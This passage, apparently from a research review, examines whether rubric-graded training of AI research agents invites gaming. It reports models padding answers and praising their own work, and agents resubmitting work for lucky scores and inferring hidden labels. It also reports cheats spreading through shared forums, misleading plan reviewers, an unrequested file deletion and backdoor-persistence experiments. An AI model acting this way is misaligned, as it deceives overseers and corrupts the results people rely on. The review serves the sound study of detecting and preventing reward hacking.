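By the end of the weak-grader runs, most of the new credits were ones that no panel member would have given. The weak grader's total score climbed steeply while the panel's levelled off, so the model was accumulating credit it hadn't earned. Accidental credits from a careless grader could explain why the share of unearned credits rose, because they make up more of the new credits once a model stops improving. But they don't persist from one grading to the next, so they wouldn't make the total climb steeply.

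Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, show the same pattern. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so somewhat larger models didn't help.

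The remaining errors under the strong grader are harder to interpret, because some of the credits the panel rejected may be disagreements between equally good graders. On a set of medical answers marked by human experts, the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80.2 out of 100, against 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members.

### Three kinds of grader error

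In the four main runs, the grader wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each error, then sorted the explanations into three groups. The last column of this table shows how each group applies to the example alignment rubric.

| Error | Share | What the grader does | How it could happen in alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 36.0% | Accepts one part of a criterion that has several | Credits a paper that states a hypothesis but not what would count against it |
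| Reading things in | 34.6% | Treats something unstated as if the work stated it | Sees error bars and assumes the researchers repeated the experiment |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Accepts something related to what the criterion requires | Accepts a discussion of deceptive abilities as a test of them |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly identical. Those proportions also barely changed during training or between subjects. Better graders seem to make the same mistakes less often, so before training starts, schools can look for criteria that are likely to cause them.

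Criterion 10 in the example rubric is whether harm falls among real users, "including the groups worst affected". Under this study's grading instructions, an answer need not cover every example that a criterion lists after "including". A grader following those instructions could pass a paper that tested only typical users, and the social-judiciousness school would lose the part of the criterion it cared about most.

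*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder form of gaming. Some answers included claims that they were correct or complied with the rubric, and the grader could give them high scores. The researchers had to regrade these answers with instructions not to reward the claims alone. In one run, the grader gave full marks to all eight attempts on 41% of questions, so the model could learn nothing from the rubric score on those questions.

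### A warning sign from the model itself

Having three frontier models check every criterion throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They found one, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how much the model's writing changes when it is shown the rubric.

At intervals during training, they show the model the criteria for a question and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable the model considers each answer, first with the criteria in view and then without them:

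$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, criteria})}{\text{length of answer}}$$

The result is normally negative, because the model wrote the answers with the criteria in view and assigns them a higher probability when it can see the criteria. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answers without seeing the criteria.

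With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked. Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. The weak grader's own scores kept rising, so they did not indicate that training should stop.

However, this signal shows only whether the model is still learning to follow the rubric, which may be incomplete. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but by then the medical answers had become worse in ways the rubric barely covered.

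### When the grader is right and the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original medical model with answers from the version trained under the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The same three models judged both times, so a lack of competence in the judges can't explain the reversal.

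The judges who didn't use the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think this rubric gap arises because people can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, and only 8.6% was on avoiding faults.

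During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for avoiding faults that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a model can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer. The answers became nearly three times as long. Those that met more presence-based criteria also made more false claims, although the proportion of claims that were false didn't increase.

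The example alignment rubric has the same imbalance. Its first ten criteria all reward including something, and only the optional eleventh penalises a fault. If all eleven have equal weight, the first ten make up 91% of the total.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The researchers told the judges without the rubric to pay special attention to factual errors, and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model. No doctors compared the two sets of answers. The result was also closer in science, where the model trained under the strong grader won 37.6% of comparisons against its original version. Each setting had only one training run, so it's hard to know how much these figures would vary.

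### Is the way we add up the criteria to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues found that presence-based criteria correlated with worse answers, but did not retrain the model on a more balanced rubric to see if the problem went away. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a different explanation, that scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points makes the answers worse.

Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and found the same pattern. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which it never trained on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user said their baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

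The incentive to name relevant items without analysing them existed before training started. When the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases, adding such a mention raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. These last two changes had practically no effect, since rewording an answer without changing its meaning also moved the reward by about a point. Alignment schools could run the same check on a draft rubric by deleting the crux experiment from a good paper and seeing how much the score falls.

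The researchers then retrained the model with identically worded criteria, but grouped them and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. The physicians' score rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. When the researchers kept the ordinary scoring and made the answers 42% shorter, the score was 27.1. So adding up credit for separate criteria causes part of the problem in medicine, and length alone doesn't explain much of it.

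After training on a fixed rubric, scores on criteria kept out of training fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. In science, the two judges disagreed about whether training had done harm. Without a rubric, one preferred the original model in about 90% of pairs and the other in about 1%, so a study that used only one of them could have reported either a large decline or a large improvement.

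A model can also neglect a quality that is in the rubric but carries little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for a chatbot into five broad qualities and tracked each during training. The total score kept rising, but the score for communication style stagnated, and scores on the criteria for concise answers fell steadily. The model gained more by adding material that might meet other criteria than by being brief.

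This is a concern for alignment schools because each crux criterion in the example rubric has only a tenth of the weight. The total could rise while the agent does worse on the one criterion that a school joined the agreement to secure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests leaving out some criteria at random as a remedy. It measures gaming by comparing the training grader with a stronger one on the same rubric, which would not detect either this problem or the rubric gap.

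### When does gaming start?

In ordinary training, nobody knows a grader's weaknesses in advance, so it is hard to tell when a model begins to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting a weakness. Its test environment, CHERRL, gives each answer an ordinary rubric score and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as particular words, phrases that bless the reader, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. The researchers can then track the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

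A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on two tasks with each of the four features. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus for the feature, and its ordinary score levelled off or fell. No gaming appeared in the other two, perhaps because the feature was so rare that the model never received the bonus.

The researchers also looked at the first 60 steps, before any gaming had begun, and asked whether successful answers already tended to have the feature. They measured this with an odds ratio:

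$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds that a successful answer has the feature}}{\text{odds that an unsuccessful answer has it}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. Gaming is taken to start at the step when the total reward has risen clearly above the ordinary score and the feature has also become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when gaming starts |
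|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health advice | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, gaming started sooner when the feature had a higher odds ratio. This is probably because, as the model learns to do the task well, it also produces more of the features that tend to accompany good answers, and so discovers the bonus. Six runs of one small model can't establish a general rule. But if the pattern does hold, an alignment research agent would learn early to game a grader that gives too much credit for limitations sections or ablation tables, because good papers often have them.

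Gaming usually spread quickly after a model discovered the bonus, except when the bonus was for the format. The model could produce the format only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable model would presumably have less trouble. Gaming could also do serious harm. The model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, while a model trained without any planted bonus scored 47.4.

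### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can stop reflecting its goal, all of which have parallels in rubric training. In the regressional kind, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for measurement errors, as when training favours answers that the grader has credited by mistake. They argue that no imperfect measure can avoid this. In the extremal kind, high scores occur under conditions where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Covering more points may well improve a short medical answer, but not one already 10,000 characters long. The causal kind occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate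 with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where a regulator offers an incentive and the agent finds an unforeseen way to earn it, which they call cobra effects after a story about people breeding cobras to claim a bounty on dead ones. Training an agent on a rubric fits this pattern, except that the agent need not have any goal of its own or understand that it is gaming the score. None of the experiments above tests a model that deliberately deceives its grader.

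### Using the same criteria for every paper

In the studies by Goel, Mahmoud and their colleagues, each question had its own criteria, and the model didn't see them during training. A shared alignment rubric would probably apply the same criteria to every paper, and schools that had negotiated it in public could hardly keep it secret. Even if they did, an agent could learn what earned points over thousands of attempts.

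Models score much higher when they know the criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical tests, the panel gave the original model an average score of 0.25 when it couldn't see the rubric and 0.75 when it could. Training with the weak grader never raised its score without the rubric in view above 0.38. A research agent that knows the shared rubric may therefore meet the easy criteria almost from the start. Those criteria would then stop affecting what it learns, and the remaining reward would come from the difficult criteria and the grader's mistakes. The self-internalization gap would also stop working as a warning sign, because it compares answers written with and without the criteria.

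Finished research has one advantage over medical advice, because a grader with access to the code and data can check whether an agent ran the ablations it mentions.

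## How have AI research agents treated fixed measures of success?

A research agent that runs its own experiments has more ways to raise a score than a model that only writes answers. It can repeat an experiment until the result looks good, figure out how the scoring works, or learn a trick from another agent. In 2026, several groups gave teams of agents a problem and a fixed measure of success, then examined what the agents did.

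These projects are evidence about the automated-research part of the scheme. No rival schools negotiated the measures, most of which were benchmarks, and nobody trained the agents on the scores. Each agent was an already trained model that saw its scores during the run and tried to improve them. Gaming under these conditions would probably get worse if training rewarded it.

### One problem and one number

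*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the technical account of Anthropic's April 2026 project in which AI agents worked on training a strong model with a weaker teacher. The problem stands in for a future one in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the agents had to get the student to outperform the teacher when they couldn't see the correct labels.

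The measure was performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score of a student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 75% without those labels has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. They did better when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction. Without that, they soon settled on a few approaches.

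The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit predictions on the same test data as often as they liked and got a PGR score each time. Some of the best result is therefore luck. Wen and colleagues call the test data held out, but they concede that it worked more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a method.

### Gaming that nobody predicted

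Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game. They kept the correct labels off the agents' machines and removed patterns that might give answers away. The agents still found four ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- They found patterns in the data that happened to accompany correct answers.
- They repeated training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest version.
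- They used the scores that came back to work out some of the hidden labels.
- On a coding task, they tested the code directly, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

The scoring program calculated PGR correctly each time. The researchers had taken for granted that the improvement should come from the teacher's labels and the student's own abilities, but PGR did not include that requirement. These cases are therefore more like a rubric gap than a grader error.

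None of the researchers had predicted any of the four. When they tried to patch the environment, the agents found new ways to game it. Capping submissions stopped the gaming only when the cap was very tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully but still gamed the score in the same ways.

This is a problem for precommitment. Schools writing a shared rubric would have to anticipate gaming before seeing any of the agent's work, and these researchers failed to anticipate it for a simpler measure they had designed themselves. The researchers could at least patch the environment as they went along, which would be harder for schools bound by an advance agreement.

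### Submitting the same work again

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an organisation that studies automated alignment research, saw one of these behaviours repeatedly. It ran fleets of four to six Claude agents, usually for about 16 hours. An automatic evaluation scored the findings each agent submitted and posted the results to a leaderboard that all the agents could see. A run produced a couple of hundred submissions.

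The team also used "check-ins", in which it copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what it was trying to do. Another model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. The team acknowledges that the agent could lie, but many of its answers were surprisingly frank.

In the first of three case studies, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented associations, such as the colour red with a dog and a triangle, without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had dismissed the practice measure as uninformative and started working directly on the one that determined its score. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise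 and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

These were small offences, and the run still produced useful work. But an agent would have the same opportunity under a rubric with a language-model grader. Suppose a paper clearly meets five of the ten criteria in the example rubric, clearly fails two, and is borderline on the other three, so the grader is equally likely to pass or fail it on each of those three. The paper's average score is 0.65. If the agent submits it 20 times and the grader's decisions are independent, it has a 93% chance of scoring 0.8 at least once.

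This trick works best on a leaderboard, which keeps the highest score. It would help less in reinforcement learning that grades each attempt once, because good and bad luck would tend to cancel out over thousands of attempts.

### An essay scored by a model

Arcadia's essay task is the closest published analogue to research scored on a rubric. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude has "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that safety researchers are adopting Claude's opinions by talking with it. There was no clear way to measure success, so a language model scored the post on several axes.

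The team hoped the agents would keep adding evidence and improving the argument. But after about 150 submissions, the content had barely changed, and most edits were to wording and sentence order. The agents had worked out almost immediately how the scoring model behaved and noticed that its scores were noisy. They all ended up resubmitting the same material over and over, waiting for a high score.

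The researchers intervened to ask for better science, but the agents followed their original instructions to maximise the score. A second run used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5 and had no interventions. It went much the same way, even though it lasted 16 hours rather than 6.

The second run contained some real research. After restarting with no memory of its earlier conversation, one agent stopped resubmitting its rivals' work and began collecting data from a forum where alignment researchers publish. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score. The agent was evidently able to do the research, so the leaderboard seems a likelier reason for stopping than a lack of ability, though this is only one agent in one run.

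The researchers had fixed the essay's conclusion in advance, which they say may have made gaming more likely. Agents told to argue for one side may have inferred that misrepresenting the evidence was acceptable. A shared rubric could avoid this by leaving results open, as the crux criteria in the example rubric do. The model also scored the essay along axes, whereas a rubric has separate criteria that are marked as met or not met. Using separate criteria might change how noisy the scores are, but the agents would still have a reason to look for the noise.

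### A test that was too easy

Arcadia's best run was the one in which the score stopped working as a measure of success. The agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered only by a chosen cue) that would survive later training, without damaging the model's general abilities. The evaluation put each submitted model through a fixed round of further training and checked whether the backdoor remained.

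The agents reached the top of the scale almost at once. With no more points to gain, they independently built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They ended up with a backdoor that survived random further training. The researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent and saw roughly the same behaviour, including the harder tests.

The team thinks the agents were free to pursue the task's intended goal because they could no longer pursue its literal one. This is plausible, but the three runs differed in many other ways. An agent that builds its own test for a backdoor can easily tell whether it is making progress, because the backdoor either survives or it doesn't, while an agent writing an essay has no such check.

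Designing an easy rubric in the hope of the same effect would be rash, because an agent learns nothing when all its attempts receive full marks. Any good work at that point would depend on habits the agent already had.

The agents in this run also described what they did in increasingly strange private jargon, which made their work hard for the researchers to verify. The team reports the same drift in its other runs. Schools that want to audit an agent's work by reading it would have the same difficulty.

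### Did the higher scores mean better methods?

An agent can game a score and still discover something useful, so the best test of its methods is how well they work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two ideas from the chat task to checking answers in mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to add or remove parts of the method. The best idea worked on both. The other, which relied on the student's own untrained guesses, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those guesses were much worse.

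The researchers also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they didn't extract the model's own judgements well enough, and they did not try more elaborate ways of doing so. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

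Even testing on different data may not reveal that a method exploits patterns in the data. In mathematics and coding, some methods that did so also scored well on questions that were harder or came from other sources, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns.

The better news comes from Anthropic's August 2026 project on ten known alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on one failure at a time, training small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

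$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the $n$th root of their product for $n$ benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, but its ordinary average would be 53%. So the agents couldn't make up for failure on one benchmark by doing well on the others, as they could with a rubric that adds up points.

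For all ten failures, a model trained with the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The benefits also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another rates the response. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure. The Petri results are more convincing because some of the unseen benchmarks closely resembled the ones the agents worked on, such as different games from the same collection.

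The methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is weak because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and had only one benchmark to improve. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark, and on another it did worse than the untrained model by 11.9% of the gap. In a larger test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, three teams each improved the benchmark they were working on, but their winning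 methods had an average effect close to zero on the other benchmarks.

Higher scores also became less informative towards the top of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions for two of the failures. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
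| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the lower half. With only four methods for each failure, the researchers can't tell whether the benefit stops or just becomes too small to measure. But the pattern resembles that of Meta's research planner, whose rubric scores kept rising after they had begun to diverge from a stronger grader's scores.

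Agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, and another model checked the code before the method could be scored. A check on general abilities rejected methods that clearly damaged them, but it could miss a drop of about 10 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, even though each lowered scores for following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Agents working under this check have no reason to avoid damage too small for it to detect.

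Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method for another chance at a better score. In others, agents copied the format of the benchmarks into their training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final check for cheating, so the true rate may be higher.

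Resubmission came to dominate Arcadia's second essay run, which used the same model. The choice of model therefore can't explain the difference, which may have more to do with the task. Chen and colleagues had their agents work on failures that several existing benchmarks could measure, and they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to judge. Schools would most need a rubric for that kind of research.

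The August project also got a more encouraging result with production models, when Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The data raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But the agent was trying to raise this score, which came from Petri, so Petri can't also serve as an independent check on the result.

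### Cheating that spreads

Agents on the same team can learn from one another. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% with the forum, although each figure comes from a single run. Agents can also pass on ways to cheat through a shared forum.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. These are some of the results, from several of the experiments:

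| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, where other agents could learn from them, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one went on to cheat.

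Agents also cheated more when they knew how the scoring worked. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading an extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated. Agents given a shared rubric would know much more than this about how to get their work accepted.

In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, the warning was much less effective, and 82% of agents cheated despite it.

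The habit of cheating was fairly easy to break. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Training could make the habit more persistent because it changes the model itself, which a fresh conversation would not undo.

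Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. A rubric could create a similar situation if it contained a criterion that good work can't meet. For instance, criterion 10 in the example rubric requires a test of harm among real users. That makes little sense for a paper on the internal workings of a model that has no users, so an honest agent would have to accept the lower score.

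A Google DeepMind experiment shows that cheating can spread without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical statements, with a fixed program checking their proofs. One agent found a flaw in the checker that let false proofs pass. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems by then, and false proofs helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

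Proof checking has about the clearest measure of success of any research task, and the agents still gamed it. A rubric for alignment papers would use much vaguer criteria and a language-model grader, so it would probably contain more flaws for an agent to find.

### Differences between models

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the model. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

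Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, covers a wider range. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some of the rates are:

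| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in rank mean little. But uncertainty of that size is too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Schools choosing a model to train as a research agent would have good reason to look at such figures first.

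Which models cheat more may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Gray Swan tests models in the form their developers release. Training one of these models on rubric scores could change how often it cheats, so the developer would have to test it again.

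## Does agreement between rivals make a rubric harder to game?

Choosing a model that rarely cheats would help, but an honest agent can still get a bad result by following a bad rubric. A shared rubric might be better because the schools check each other's criteria for loopholes. It might also be worse, if negotiation removes whatever the schools disagree about and leaves a list that any competent agent can satisfy.

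Nobody has compared a rubric negotiated by rival schools with one written by a single school. The evidence comes from related work on writing rubrics automatically, on whether experts agree about research, and on training models with several judges instead of one.

### Opponents looking for holes

An opponent reads a rubric looking for ways the other side could get points without earning them. Criterion 9 in the example rubric requires a test of whether a method strengthens deceptive abilities, and a social-judiciousness researcher would ask whether a single quiz question about lying counts as a test. Criterion 10 concerns harm to real users, and a takeover-avoidance researcher could ask whether a customer satisfaction survey would satisfy it. Negotiation would probably tighten the wording of both criteria.

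Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tested a version of this in which language models do the attacking. Their system writes a rubric for a single question, then repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should get full marks despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the grader does give full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect makes the answer substantially worse.
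2. A repairer rewrites the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks. A reviewer checks that the new wording catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the answer got full marks.

Yang and colleagues measured a rubric's quality by taking pairs of answers with a known winner and counting how often the rubric gave the winner the higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass did so 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of questions. The attacks and repairs raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. Much of the gain depended on trying to exploit the rubric, since the figure was only 72.8% when the system wrote sample answers without that aim. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did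 best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

This is decent evidence that looking for holes before training improves a rubric. The same small model served as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer. Rival schools differ from one another much more than copies of one model do, so they might find holes that it missed. However, the method relies on a judge that can determine whether a defect is real. Most people can agree that Paris is not in Asia, but two alignment schools may disagree about whether leaving out a test of deceptive abilities is a defect, and they have no judge to settle the question.

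Rivalry also draws attention to only some of a rubric's loopholes. The models and agents in earlier experiments padded their answers, praised their own work, resubmitted it until they got lucky, and worked out hidden labels from their scores. None of these tricks favours one school over the other, so neither school has a special reason to look for them. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' system succeeds by finding any serious defect. Schools could add such an attacker to their negotiations, but the benefit would then come from the attacker, not the rivalry.

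### What the schools would agree on first

Rival schools agree most easily on form and procedure, so eight of the ten criteria in the example rubric concern things like ablations and released code. This matters for gaming because research agents can easily meet criteria about form.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that agreement between rivals doesn't make a rubric harder to game. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six language models wrote using only literature up to 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods to the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The criteria that rivals would accept first are therefore likely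 to be ones, like presentation, that agents can already meet, and training on those teaches an agent very little.

Substance is harder to agree on even without rival schools. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on, both for the experts and the language models that scored the same ideas. A research rubric can hardly omit soundness, but a criterion that experts apply differently gives an agent a noisy signal.

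Rival schools can also agree on substance less than they appear to. Jha and colleagues accept that outside evaluations of models could serve several ideals of alignment, but point out that these evaluations vary widely in subject and method. People worried about social harms could want an audit for demographic bias and get one of whether a model can copy itself, and the reverse could happen to people worried about a takeover. Both schools might accept a criterion such as "an independent party evaluated the model", and an agent could then meet it with whichever evaluation was easier to run.

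They also argue that checking whether a system performs a fixed task is often easier than checking whether it avoids all the ways it could go wrong. Social judiciousness and takeover avoidance are both mainly about avoiding bad effects, so each school's central concern is hard to write down as a criterion. The medical rubrics, which rivals had not negotiated, had the same problem, with about 90% of their weight on presence-based criteria.

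The schools could still insist on crux criteria, as they do in the example. Negotiation would then protect the rubric from gaming unless those criteria ended up too vague or carried too little weight.

### How far do alignment researchers agree?

TASTE, Baig and colleagues' study of research proposals, gives the best measurement so far. Researchers' first preferences agreed about as often as chance, so Baig and colleagues filtered them to build a usable test for AI models. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear.

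This left 92 pairs, on which Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, agreement was 83%.

These figures show that experienced researchers can agree about some alignment research, but much of the agreement came from dropping close calls. Among confident judgements on proposals that addressed the same question, the two-point rule raised agreement from 68% to 83% by removing more than two-thirds of the comparisons. If schools built a rubric in the same way, it would work on clear cases and leave out the contested ones.

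Discussion also didn't increase overall agreement between separate pairs of researchers. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's revised preferences with those of a second pair that had discussed the same proposals separately. Across all levels of confidence, agreement between the two pairs was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards. It rose only for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%. Two sets of negotiators from the same schools might therefore agree on quite different rubrics.

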